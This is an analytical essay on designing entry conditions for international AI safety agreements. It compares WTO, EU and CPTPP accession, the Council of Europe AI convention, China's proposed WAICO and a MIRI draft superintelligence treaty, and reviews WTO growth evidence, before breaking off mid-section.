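# Designing Accession Conditions for International AI Safety Agreements with States Whose Rules Differ

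## What accession conditions are and how states join agreements

Accession means joining an existing international agreement or organisation on terms that its members accept. Accession conditions are the changes that a state must make, or promise to make, before those members let it in. A trade organisation may ask an applicant to break up a state import monopoly, and the European Union asks applicants to adopt the whole body of EU law. An agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) safety could similarly require a state to make developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, report serious accidents.

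An international AI safety agreement may need to include divergent states, meaning states whose laws, institutions or aims differ sharply from what it requires. For example, a country with a leading developer might have no law that lets anyone demand safety records from a company. Its secrecy rules might bar foreigners from the computing centres where the largest models run. Or the government might own or direct the developer, in which case an independent regulator would have to be independent of the government that appoints it, and it is not obvious what that would mean in practice. Existing members can ask a divergent state to change before it joins, admit it on a promise to change later, relax the rules for it or leave it out, but each option has drawbacks.

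AI agreements already exist, with differing entry rules, but none has yet run a demanding accession process. Experience with such processes comes from other fields, mostly trade and European integration, so any lessons for AI are inferences. AI differs from trade in at least one way that matters here, because exporters notice a tariff at the border and complain about it, while no one is naturally placed to complain when a company skips a safety test inside its own data centre.

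### Signature, ratification, accession and reservation

A treaty binds a state once the state has given its "consent to be bound". The glossary of South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, lists the acts that can express this consent as definitive signature, ratification, acceptance, approval and accession. Many treaties make signature subject to ratification, and such a non-definitive signature does not establish consent, according to the UN glossary entry in FOPL's *Useful to know in the context of TPP and copyright treaties*, a page from an Ontario library federation. The state becomes a party only when it later ratifies the treaty, usually after a parliament or some other domestic authority has approved.

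Accession is how states that did not sign a treaty can join it. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* defines it as the act by which a state accepts the chance to join a treaty that others have already negotiated and signed, with the same legal effect as ratification. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of select depositary terms*, a state can accede only if the treaty provides for it or all the parties later agree to it. General treaty law otherwise leaves it to the treaty's text to set who may accede and what they must do first. Drafters can let every state accede or only a short list, and can require a single document or ten years of reform.

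An accession condition requires a state to adjust to the treaty, whereas a reservation adjusts the treaty's obligations to suit the state. *Terms for UN Member State Treaty Actions, as RESERVATIONS* (2013), from the Women's UN Report Network (WUNRN), reproduces the UN definition of a reservation: a declaration by which a state purports to exclude or alter the legal effect of certain provisions as they apply to itself. If a divergent state could join an AI agreement with a reservation against inspections, even a carefully drafted inspection condition would have little effect. Whoever writes the conditions therefore has to settle the reservations clause at the same time.

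An optional protocol is a tidier way to let states take on different levels of obligation. It is a separate instrument, ratified on its own, that adds rights and duties to a main treaty. When only some parties accept it, the result is what the United Nations Treaty Collection calls a "two-tier system".

The organisations below use "accession" for the whole process of joining, which may take a decade, and not just for the final legal act. In the EU's case, the final act is a new treaty that the existing members and the new one sign and ratify together, which is not accession in the strict sense.

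### Three entry procedures

The World Trade Organization (WTO) admits new members under Article XII of its founding agreement, "on terms to be agreed". *Committing to Grow* (Brotto, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) points out that the article doesn't specify those terms, so the existing members decide them. When a state applies, the WTO forms a working party, which any interested member may join; these have ranged from 17 to 62 members. The applicant writes a memorandum describing its entire trade regime, and its answers to members' questions show where its laws conflict with WTO rules. The working party then holds meetings, each followed by more questions. Vanuatu and Samoa needed two meetings, and Russia needed 31. In parallel, individual members negotiate with the applicant over tariffs and access for services. The results are combined into a package containing the working party's report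 and a protocol of accession, the legal instrument that sets out the terms. The working party adopts the package by consensus, meaning that no member objects, and then the WTO's General Council does the same. *WTO Accessions*, a page from the US Trade Representative, notes that the Council decides by consensus even though the WTO Agreement provides for votes on accession.

Joining the WTO takes an average of 9.3 years from application to entry. The Kyrgyz Republic took 2.8 years and Seychelles took 19.9. The WTO keeps a database of the commitments made by the 38 members that have joined this way. Some of those commitments go beyond what older members accept for themselves, as China's did. Entry was easier under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. More than 60 former colonies, overseas territories and provisional members joined it more or less by sending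 a notification, without making any reforms.

Brotto and colleagues give two examples of members' questions leading to reforms. Members of Viet Nam's working party objected to the country's limits on foreign investment, such as minimum export requirements for foreign-owned firms. The legislature passed a new investment law in 2005, which took full effect in July 2006, and Viet Nam joined in 2007. In Comoros, which joined in 2024, the main dispute was over a state monopoly on rice imports. The government resisted through several rounds of questions and then ended the monopoly by presidential decree in June 2023. It also agreed to replace its internal taxes with a value-added tax, but only after joining, so members could not check this reform before approving the accession, as they could with the end of the monopoly.

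The European Union publishes its demands in advance. Any European state that respects the Union's values may apply, and must then meet the Copenhagen criteria of 1993. The European Parliament's *The Enlargement of the Union* lists these as stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law and human rights; a market economy that can withstand competition inside the EU; and the ability to take on the obligations of membership, including the *acquis*, the body of EU law. The EU splits the *acquis* into more than 30 policy chapters, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, first screens the candidate's laws in each one. The Commission may recommend opening benchmarks, which the candidate must meet before talks on a chapter start. For most chapters the EU also sets closing benchmarks, which the candidate must meet before talks end. The chapters on courts, fundamental rights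 and justice open early and close last. The member governments decide unanimously on candidate status, on starting negotiations, and on opening and closing chapters. An accession treaty then fixes the terms, including any transitional periods and any safeguard clause, which lets existing members suspend benefits if the newcomer breaks its commitments. The European Parliament must consent to the treaty, and under the procedure in the European Commission's *Steps towards joining*, the candidate and every member state must ratify it.

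Montenegro, an EU candidate, provisionally closed the negotiating chapters on taxation and regional policy with the EU on 19 November 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Enlargement* (2026). That brought the number of provisionally closed chapters to 25 out of 33, according to The Brussels Times' *Montenegro nears EU accession goal as two more negotiation chapters closed* (2026). No chapter is final until all are agreed. Until then, the EU can reopen any of them and continues to monitor how Montenegro implements the rules.

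The third procedure is accession to an existing trade pact, such as the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which has 12 members. In the pact's early years, applicants met informally with members to clear up "bilateral irritants," and members asked them not to reopen rules they considered settled, as the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *A New Approach to Managing CPTPP Accessions* recounts. The CPTPP Commission, the members' joint decision-making body, put the procedure in writing in its *Decision by the Commission of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific* (2019). The applicant notifies New Zealand, which keeps the treaty's documents. The Commission then decides whether to begin and sets up a working group. At the group's first meeting, the applicant lists the domestic laws it still has to change. Within 30 days, it submits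 its offers on market access and the existing measures it wants to exempt. It has to show how it will comply with all of the existing rules, so the negotiations cover access and exemptions but do not change the treaty's text. The working group reports by consensus, and the Commission approves by consensus. The applicant then has six months, which members can extend, to deposit its instrument of accession. It becomes a party 60 days after that deposit or after the last member has completed its own procedures, whichever is later.

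Under that decision, an applicant "must" demonstrate the means by which it will comply, but when it deposits its instrument, it only "should" demonstrate that it has completed the changes to its laws. A drafter who copies the decision but wants strict conditions would use "must" for both requirements.

The members also apply the Auckland principles, which include readiness to meet the pact's high standards and a record of keeping commitments. Alexander (2024), in *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, a British minister's statement to Parliament, mentions them alongside the decision of November 2024 to open talks with Costa Rica. Negotiators finished those talks in May 2026, days before a new president, Laura Fernández, took office, but on 28 October she announced that Costa Rica would not join. Urías (2026), in *Claves para entender el motivo por el que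 Costa Rica rechazó adherirse*, reports opposition from dairy, beef and palm oil producers, and a government that saw little to gain because existing treaties already cover nearly all of the country's exports. Costa Rica had a good "outside option", the usual term for what a state can get by staying out or by joining something else. La Nación's *Esta es la carta con la que Costa Rica comunicó decisión* prints the letter of 13 November in which the acting trade minister told the members, after four years of work, that Costa Rica would not sign.

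### Adopted, applied, still there

Whether an accession condition "worked" depends on which of three tests one uses, and a lot of disagreement about accession comes from people using different tests.

Suppose a state wants to join an AI safety agreement whose members require a law obliging developers to report serious incidents to a national office. The adoption test is whether the law exists, which anyone can check in the official gazette. The application test is whether reports arrive, the office follows them up, and companies that hide incidents are penalised. This is much harder to judge from abroad, because an office with no reports may reflect either a lack of incidents or a failure to report them. The persistence test is whether the law is still applied after the state has joined and circumstances have changed, for example when an election or leadership reshuffle brings in a government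 that considers the reporting office a nuisance. If companies still report and the office still investigates two years later, the reform has lasted. If the office has lost its staff, or the state's favourite laboratory has an exemption, the reform has not lasted, even though the law is still in force.

A state that passes only the adoption test shows surface compliance, meaning it has the required law or body but not the conduct that the law was supposed to bring about. Lasting reform also requires passing the application and persistence tests. Nobody can run the persistence test on the day of entry, because it measures what the state does after it has received the reward. Application before entry still provides some evidence, and the EU has come to rely on it. When Albania met its interim benchmarks on the rule of law, WeBalkans' *Albania one step closer to the EU after meeting fundamentals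 benchmarks* described the next phase as one of "implementation, solid track records and lasting results".

States do not always meet the tests in that order. In a country where the government directs its AI companies closely, developers might report every incident to a ministry because an official told them to, although no law requires it. Such a state passes the application test but fails the adoption test. Members might fairly reply that an unpublished instruction can be withdrawn overnight without their noticing. But if they looked only for statutes, they would misjudge the state, and such cases are most likely to come up in divergent states.

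### The selection effect

States may join an agreement partly because they already plan the reforms it requires, while others may stay out because they do not want those reforms. Comparing members with outsiders can therefore overstate the agreement's influence, a problem known as the selection effect. Suppose ten states join the invented agreement and all ten have incident-reporting laws within three years, while only two of ten comparable outsiders do. The comparison suggests that membership produced eight laws. But if seven of the joiners already had reporting bills before their parliaments when they applied, the agreement may account for the other three laws, plus whatever it did to help pass the seven bills.

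Nobody can observe what a state that applied would have done had it never applied. Following a single reform closely helps a bit. The Comorian government's resistance over rice is some evidence that it would not have acted unprompted, which a before-and-after count cannot provide. But governments sometimes want a reform and are glad to have foreigners to blame for it. Brotto and colleagues note that governments may use WTO commitments to lock in changes they already favour. In that case the law would have come anyway, and the agreement at most helps it last.

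Selection can distort measurements of a condition's effects, but a designer may want it. If only sincere applicants will accept a condition, members can learn who is sincere even if the condition changes no one's behaviour, though they should not count this as reform.

### Two ways for a condition to fail

A condition can admit a state that does not change its behavior. The state might open an incident-reporting office and receive the benefits of membership but never file reports, while other members relax their precautions because they expect those reports. A condition can also exclude a state whose partial compliance would have reduced risk. If a state would have reported incidents faithfully but refused to admit foreign inspectors, an agreement that required both would keep out an unverified partner but also deprive members of the incident reports. Much the same happens when an applicant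 withdraws because of the terms.

Stricter terms tend to reduce the risk of admitting a state that cheats but raise the risk of excluding one that would have complied. Cheating by a member may eventually cause a scandal, but nobody records what an excluded state would have done, which probably biases negotiators towards strictness. In trade this bias may be tolerable, because a country that stays out bears much of the loss itself. If a frontier AI accident can do damage across borders, the members of an AI agreement would share the harm from having kept a state out. This last point is an inference about AI that trade records cannot confirm.

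## Deciding whom to admit and what membership offers

The members of an AI safety agreement have to decide how many states they want to admit before they can decide what an applicant must change. Each additional government has to accept the terms, so the more states the members want to include, the less they can usually require. Political scientists call this the trade-off between breadth and depth.

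### Why wide agreements tend to be shallow

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, argued that high compliance with a treaty may show only that the treaty is shallow. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the treaty, the more each member gains by cheating while the others comply, and the heavier the punishment needed to deter cheating. Governments that don't want to punish one another therefore sign shallow treaties, which they have little temptation to break. The paper was a reply to scholars who inferred that enforcement matters little because states keep most of their treaty promises even though violations are rarely punished.

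Members could easily comply with an AI agreement without changing anything they do. If they promise to "promote" safety testing, and their companies already run tests, the secretariat will report full compliance in the first year. This is related to the selection effect, because the states have chosen duties that fit what they already planned to do.

One remedy that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom considered was to restrict membership to states that would seldom need to break the rules. Those states can set and enforce a stricter standard, which may more than make up for leaving the others out. The group can also grow if the most willing states set the standard first and admit others as they become willing, and the reluctant states then have no vote when it is set. The obvious difficulty for AI is that the most willing states may not be the ones with the dangerous laboratories.

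Gilligan's (2004) *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* traces the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments to the assumption that every member must adopt the same level of policy, so that admitting a reluctant state lowers the level for everyone. If each member can have its own level, the reluctant state accepts a modest duty, the others keep their demanding ones, and in Gilligan's model the trade-off disappears. WTO tariffs work somewhat like this, since each applicant negotiates its own. In an AI agreement, a state with no frontier developer might only have to track sales of advanced chips, while a state with several would have to let inspectors monitor large training runs.

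How far this applies to AI depends on how the harm arises. A tariff cut in one country benefits exporters whatever its neighbour does. But if one badly run project could cause a disaster for everybody, or if companies can move their riskiest work to whichever member has the lightest duties, one state's weak duties reduce the value of the stricter duties others accept. Setting different duties for different members therefore solves part of the problem, but some duties probably have to be common to all.

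### The Council of Europe convention

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened for signature the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructed the negotiations partly from interviews with participants, and found that the drafters disagreed from the start over whether to prioritise wide participation or ambitious terms. Germany, France, Spain and several other EU governments, along with the European Commission, preferred wide participation to an ambitious text that few would join. The United States, Canada, Japan and the UK also pushed for flexibility. Civil society groups such as Access Now warned that the result would be a statement of principles with little binding force.

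The EU had little reason to worry about the convention's obligations, because its own AI Act already placed heavier duties on its members and its officials knew that complying with the Act would satisfy the convention. The EU will therefore probably have an excellent compliance record, but by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument, that record would not be evidence that the convention changed its behavior.

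Council of Europe members, the EU and the eleven non-member states that took part in the drafting, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico, can sign and ratify the convention without a prior review of their laws. China, India and Brazil are not on that list and would need an invitation. A Council of Europe note (2025) sets out the steps. By custom, the applicant's foreign minister writes to ask for an invitation. The secretariat consults all member states and any non-member parties to the convention. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member governments, then decides by a qualified majority, but only if every party to the convention consents. An invitation lapses after five years, and the Committee cannot issue one until the convention is in force.

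So a single party can keep a state out without giving a reason. The accession article, whose text appears in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), lists no reforms that would earn an invitation. The preamble refers to cooperation with states that "share the same values", which gives a justice ministry little guidance on what to draft. The convention is therefore more like the WTO, where existing members decide the terms case by case, than the EU, which publishes its criteria. A state whose rules differ could spend years reforming them and still be vetoed by a party that had never said what changes it wanted.

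The convention's duties are flexible, especially for companies. Every party must apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, Article 3(1)(b) requires a party to "address risks and impacts" and to declare how it will do so. A party can apply the convention's main chapters to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it may amend its declaration at any time. Norway declared that it would apply the main chapters, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures.

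Hoxtell traces this clause to a dispute between the EU and the United States. EU officials wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, with a right to opt out. US negotiators, who had no federal law that would let them bind AI companies in general, said they could accept binding rules only for government uses, with companies covered where a state opted in. The final clause largely followed the American version, although the Commission secured a requirement that states declare their choice. The clause is close to what Gilligan had in mind, since it lets states with different laws join at different levels. It is less useful as a model for frontier AI, because private companies build most frontier systems and the treaty's flexibility applies to its coverage of companies.

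The two sides swapped positions in a second dispute, over national security. US officials wanted the convention to cover security uses of AI, partly because a state such as China could then not become a party without accepting limits on its security services. The Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU governments had just taken national security out of the AI Act, and Article 3 of the convention exempts it. If the US had prevailed, an ordinary duty would have worked as an entry condition without appearing in the accession article. Drafters should look for such duties in their own texts, since they may unintentionally exclude a state or admit one that someone meant to exclude.

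The convention also leaves out national defence and most research on systems that developers have not yet released. A company could therefore train a dangerous model and run it internally, largely outside the treaty, unless its testing threatened human rights, democracy or the rule of law. However, Article 34 closes a common loophole by forbidding all reservations except one for federal states.

The convention is not yet in force, although some reports say it is. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, and in October 2026 the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page kept by the Dutch government, still listed that ratification as the only one, alongside 21 signatories. The EU is not a member of the Council, so its ratification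 counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more had arrived the day after that copy of the page was made, the convention's waiting period would put entry into force no earlier than 1 February 2027. Despite its breadth, the treaty binds nobody two years after it opened, and no outside state can yet apply to join.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025, China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), open to any sovereign state. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026) lists eight more that signed within about two weeks: Brunei,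 Togo, Iran, Sudan, Viet Nam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. That brought the total to at least 37 signatories by the end of the month.

The ministry's announcement gives the organisation's seat as Shanghai and lists its aims, which include guiding AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", but it does not quote the membership article. Readers will need that article to compare WAICO's entry rule with another body's, because the published analysis is based on the proposal.

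*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), a June draft mostly by researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is the most systematic analysis. It codes fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions by who may enter, how developed the organisation is, and what it emphasises. Four were open to all states: WAICO, the 2023 Chinese initiative that preceded it, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and the UN's new dialogue and scientific panel. Another four, including the Council of Europe convention, admitted states on the basis of shared values. The other seven selected members by region, by capability or as a club.

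Guey and colleagues scored each of the fifteen instruments by adding up its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the Council of Europe convention −1.5 and the EU's AI Act −2. They concluded that no established multilateral body combined universal membership, no test of values and a focus on development. WAICO also scored one out of five for having a charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and defined membership. That score is now out of date, because WAICO gained a founding agreement and a list of members at the signing.

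The scale puts rights and safety on the same side, which is a drawback for anyone designing a safety agreement. A government can reject any test of its political system and still be willing to have its laboratories inspected, and the index cannot show this. The action plan that China published with the proposal does include safety and controllability among its principles. Guey and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They assessed WAICO from a founding statement but several rivals from negotiated legal texts, and they have not tested whether independent coders would reach the same scores.

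They also predicted that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, and that its founding terms would contain no political condition. The signatures so far broadly fit the first prediction, and WAICO probably doesn't require members to be democracies, since it admits Iran, Sudan and Russia. Georgia has signed both WAICO's agreement and the Council of Europe convention, which complicates the picture of two opposed camps and shows that a state can join one body without giving up the other.

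### The superintelligence draft

The deepest of the three designs is only a draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects such a system to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The treaty would ban new training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 for all 16 in 2025) would have to be in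 a monitored facility.

The United States and China would run the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. They would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, which would act by consensus, so each would have a veto. Each would also station inspectors wherever a member wanted to carry out a monitored training run, and the run could not start until both countries had approved it in writing. A laboratory in France, for example, would need permission from the US and Chinese governments. Amendments would take effect when the Council agreed to them, and other members could only recommend them. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI, and they allow for the Council to expand.

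Another version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, spreads power more widely. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members, and most decisions need only a majority. All parties have a vote in a general conference. A middle power would find this version easier to join, but the United States and China might find it harder, since other states could outvote them on inspections of their own sites. The council's make-up is therefore part of what membership offers, and giving one state more voting power leaves others with less.

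The conditions in both versions concern chips, training and research rather than an applicant's political system, so they ought to suit states that differ sharply in other ways. But some of these duties extend far into domestic law. Scher and colleagues would have every member protect whistleblowers who report violations to the agreement's technical body, void any confidentiality contract that prevents such reports, and offer the whistleblowers asylum. A government that treats such disclosures as espionage may find this reform harder than the cap on training.

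By default, members would not sell AI chips or the machines that make them to non-members, and would need authorisation to sell non-members other advanced chips. Members could by default sell chips to each other, but selling chip-making equipment would require the Council's consensus and an assessment of whether the buyer might divert it or leave the agreement. The rule for equipment is stricter because chips become obsolete in a few years while a factory keeps producing them, so a state could join, build up an industry and then withdraw. A withdrawing member would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters.

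If a state inside or outside the agreement moves towards superintelligence, the draft authorises "protective actions". Members would normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, but they could then sabotage computer systems, seize chips or bomb a facility, and other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but many international lawyers would dispute that the right applies so long before an attack. The threat of such actions also creates a practical problem for accession, because the law of treaties voids consent that a state gives under an unlawful threat of force. If a government joined because it feared an air strike, its successor could use that as an argument for leaving.

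The draft is strict towards outsiders because its drafters think a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once". That view rules out Gilligan's solution, at least for the central ban, because a member bound by a lighter version of the ban would be as dangerous as a non-member. Readers who think the danger is smaller or more gradual will see less reason to accept such drawbacks for the sake of uniformity.

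### Benefits that members can withhold

The main benefit of an AI safety agreement is a lower risk of catastrophe, which members cannot withhold from states that stay out. Each government therefore has a reason to let others bear the burdens of inspection and delay. To encourage states to join, members need to offer benefits that they can reserve for themselves and that outweigh the burden of an applicant's reforms. The applicant also has to believe that it will receive them.

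Advanced chips are the strongest candidate for a benefit to withhold from non-members, because few firms can make them. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs most AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the best factories depend on. Two or three companies dominate the supply of memory. Members who controlled these firms could deny chips to almost any state. The threat is weakest against China, the most important state with divergent rules, because its domestic supply chain already produces some notable AI chips. MIRI's plan avoids this difficulty by making China a founding member.

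Rented computing power is easier to withdraw than chips. A member state that rents out time in its data centres can cut off a customer within a day, but it can disable a chip it has already delivered only if that ability was built in. Members can also expand an applicant's rented access in steps as it carries out its reforms. Scher and colleagues would let non-members rent monitored chips remotely, though they mention a ban as an option. Allowing rentals gives up some leverage but lets members see what non-members are doing with the chips.

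Members can withhold access to a model only while its developer runs it on its own servers. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them, and members can no longer offer access as a reward for joining. Members who want to offer model access would need rules on publication, or at least some confidence that the best published model is much worse than the best private one.

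Members could refuse to share safety research, testing methods or warnings about newly discovered flaws with states outside the agreement, but this would increase the danger from any unsafe systems those states run. Withholding chips from an unmonitored laboratory, by contrast, reduces the danger even if the state never joins. The nature of the risk therefore suggests that members should bargain with whatever would be dangerous in unmonitored hands and share safety information freely. They could still reserve more expensive help, such as training inspectors or paying for a new regulator, for states that join.

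### Exclusion and rival organisations

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues for hard exclusion in a separate essay about states that refuse to join. Companies in those states could skip safety costs and undercut members' companies, which would lobby their own governments to stay out as well. Researchers might move there, and even a few would matter because so few people can advance frontier AI. Members might secretly place forbidden work in a laboratory there. Even a harmless non-member costs money to monitor. The team would therefore offer applicants supervised computing, technical assistance and help with monitoring costs, and would ban imports of AI services from states that stayed out. It would also forbid members' citizens and companies from helping with banned research anywhere.

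The historical examples in Scher and colleagues' paper are less encouraging than its conclusion. They concede that severe sanctions were not enough to stop North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Exclusion made the programme expensive, which may have deterred other governments, but it did not lead North Korea to reform.

The main objection to exclusion is that dissatisfied states may build a new institution to contest the rules of the existing one. Guey and colleagues call this "competitive regime creation", a term from the political scientists Morse and Keohane. They interpret WAICO as an example and suggest that it will attract governments that have felt like guests in Western-led bodies. This is plausible, though the record doesn't show that exclusion caused WAICO. China published its own governance initiative in 2023, before the Council of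 Europe convention existed, and had long wanted to write rules rather than follow them, so a more welcoming convention might have made little difference.

A rival organisation, whatever its origin, reduces what members can demand. Suppose a government values membership of an AI safety agreement at 10 and puts the burden of the required reforms at 7. It joins and is 3 better off. Then a rival offers it benefits worth 5 with no reforms. If the government can belong to only one of them, the rival is the better choice, and the members must drop reforms with a burden of at least 2 or offer more. Costa Rica's new government made a similar comparison in October 2026, when it decided not to join the trans-Pacific trade pact even though negotiators had finished the entry talks, but its alternative was existing trade treaties rather than a rival organisation.

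As Georgia's two signatures show, a state may be able to belong to both organisations, which could change this calculation. The rival would then reduce the value of membership only where it supplied the same thing. A seat in Shanghai and a training programme for officials would not replace a supply of advanced chips, so the government in the example would still gain 3 by joining the safety agreement. If the rival also supplied chips, membership would be worth only 5 more than the rival's free offer. The burden of the reforms would still be 7, so the government would lose 2 by joining. The members of a safety agreement should therefore worry much more about a second source of chips than about double membership. They have little reason to forbid double membership, because some states would choose the rival if forced to choose.

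Harsh export rules may help create a rival source of chips. A large state that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to make its own, and once it does, it can sell them to others on easier terms. Denying it chips may still give members several valuable years, particularly if they use that time to negotiate. If AI is advancing fast, those years could be most of the time that matters. But the leverage declines over time, and it may be gone if members save it for a later round of bargaining.

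### A worked comparison

This example uses invented numbers and assumes that the world's risk from frontier AI is spread evenly over frontier activity. If a high entry bar attracts states with half of that activity and cuts their risk by 60%, total risk falls by 30%. If a low bar attracts states with 95% of the activity but cuts their risk by only 25%, total risk falls by about 24%, roughly 6 percentage points less than under the high bar.

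The high bar loses its lead if strict rules push a little over a fifth of the members' frontier work to states outside the agreement. If a third moves, the high bar covers only a third of the world's activity, and its total falls from 30% to 20%, below the low bar's.

An agreement with two levels of duty does better than one with either level alone, if states sort themselves as the designer hopes. Half of the activity falls under the strict duties and another 45% under the light ones, which together cut the total by about 41%. Relocation also does less damage, because work that moves from the strict group to the light group still falls under some rules. If a third of the strict group's work moves this way, the total is still cut by about 35%.

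| Entry rule | Activity covered | Cut in the risk from it | Cut in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High bar | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Low bar | 95% | 25% | about 24% |
| High bar, a third of members' work moves outside | 33% | 60% | 20% |
| Two levels | 50% strict, 45% light | 60% and 25% | about 41% |
| Two levels, a third of the strict group's work moves to the light group | 33% strict, 62% light | 60% and 25% | about 35% |

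Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The relocation figure determines the ranking and is probably the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how tightly members control chips and whether researchers are willing to move. The assumption that risk is spread evenly may be a bigger problem. If most of the danger comes from three or four laboratories, a high bar that covers half of the world's activity but misses two of them achieves far less than 30%, and a low bar that covers them all but only requires them to "promote" safety may achieve almost nothing. In that case a designer would do better to start with the states that host those laboratories, work out the strictest terms each would accept, and then choose the entry rule for everyone else.

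## Estimating what demanding entry terms achieve: the WTO record

Anyone choosing between strict and lenient entry terms needs to estimate how much strict terms change the states that accept them. The WTO has the best record for this, because researchers can compare states that negotiated their entry with former colonies that joined GATT by notification.

Most of this research measures economic growth, which is not what a designer of accession conditions most wants to know. Tang and Wei (2008), in *The Value of Making Commitments Externally*, looked for data on how closely each new member kept its promises and found none. The WTO Secretariat reviews members' trade policies, but Tang and Wei concluded after talking to WTO staff that the reviews do not show which commitments a country has met. Growth figures, by contrast, exist for nearly every country and year.

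### Growth before and after entry

Tang and Wei studied 42 developing countries that joined GATT or the WTO between 1990 and 2001. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose growth rises from 1% to 4% in the joining countries and from 2% to 3% elsewhere. The estimated effect of joining is the 3-point rise minus the 1-point rise, or 2 percentage points. Subtracting the change elsewhere removes the effect of a worldwide boom that lifts both groups.

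Their version estimates a separate effect for each year from two years before entry to five years after:

growth = the country's usual rate + an effect of the calendar year + an effect of the country's previous income + an effect of being *s* years from entry

The comparison group was other developing countries, most of which were already WTO members. The estimates therefore concern what happened to countries around the time they joined, and provide little evidence on whether members in general do better than outsiders.

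In the year before entry, the joining countries' growth rose by about 2.4 percentage points relative to the comparison group, and it stayed high for several years. Growth may have risen before entry because applicants carried out reforms to get in, or because members tended to admit countries whose economies were already improving.

Tang and Wei ran the same test on 44 countries that joined between 1955 and 1989, when GATT required little of developing countries, and found no statistically significant gain. They describe the estimates for these countries as much smaller than those for later joiners, but their results only partly support this. In the first year after entry, the estimate was 2.6 points for the earlier joiners and 2.5 for the later ones. The 2.6 figure was less precise, so chance could more easily explain it. The contrast between the two periods is therefore fairly weak evidence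 that demanding terms matter.

### Countries that joined without negotiating

A better test compares countries that joined at around the same time under different procedures. Until the end of 1994, a former colony of a GATT member could join under Article XXVI 5(c) if the former colonial power sponsored it. Existing members could not block its entry, so they could not demand reforms in return. In the sample, 17 countries joined this way and 25 had to negotiate.

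| | Negotiated entry | Entry without negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 25 | 17 |
| Average growth over the eight years before entry | −0.7% | 1.5% |
| Average growth over the three years after entry | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| Countries that grew faster after entry | 18 | 8 |
| Estimated gain in the second year after entry | 4.2 points | 0.8 points |

The 0.8-point gain is too small to distinguish from zero, so the overall growth effect came from the countries that had to negotiate. Private investment as a share of the economy followed a similar pattern. In the third year after entry, it was about 18% higher in the negotiating countries and 3% higher in the others. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the paper because both groups received the benefits of membership but only one had to make extensive commitments.

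But the two groups differed in other ways. The former colonies included many small island states and African countries, while 14 of the 25 negotiators were leaving central planning. Several of these had been through a severe slump, as the average of −0.7% suggests, and economies tend to grow quickly after one. Tang and Wei reply that these countries joined on average 8.7 years after their change of regime, and in widely varying years, so a post-communist rebound would not coincide with entry. They concede that agreements with the European Union, mostly signed between 1993 and 1996, may explain part of the growth.

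Among the 11 negotiators that were not transition economies, growth still rose by more than 2 points in each of the first two years after entry. But in the year before entry, the gain was only 0.6 points and not statistically significant. The rise before entry among negotiators as a whole therefore came mainly from transition economies, and it is harder to attribute to accession than the rise after entry.

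### Application and entry

Selection could still explain these results if reform-minded governments are the ones that apply. Tang and Wei tested this using the delay between application and entry. For countries that joined between 1995 and 2001, the median wait was 71 months, or almost six years. If growth rises only because a reforming government has taken office, most of the improvement should follow the application, and entry should add little.

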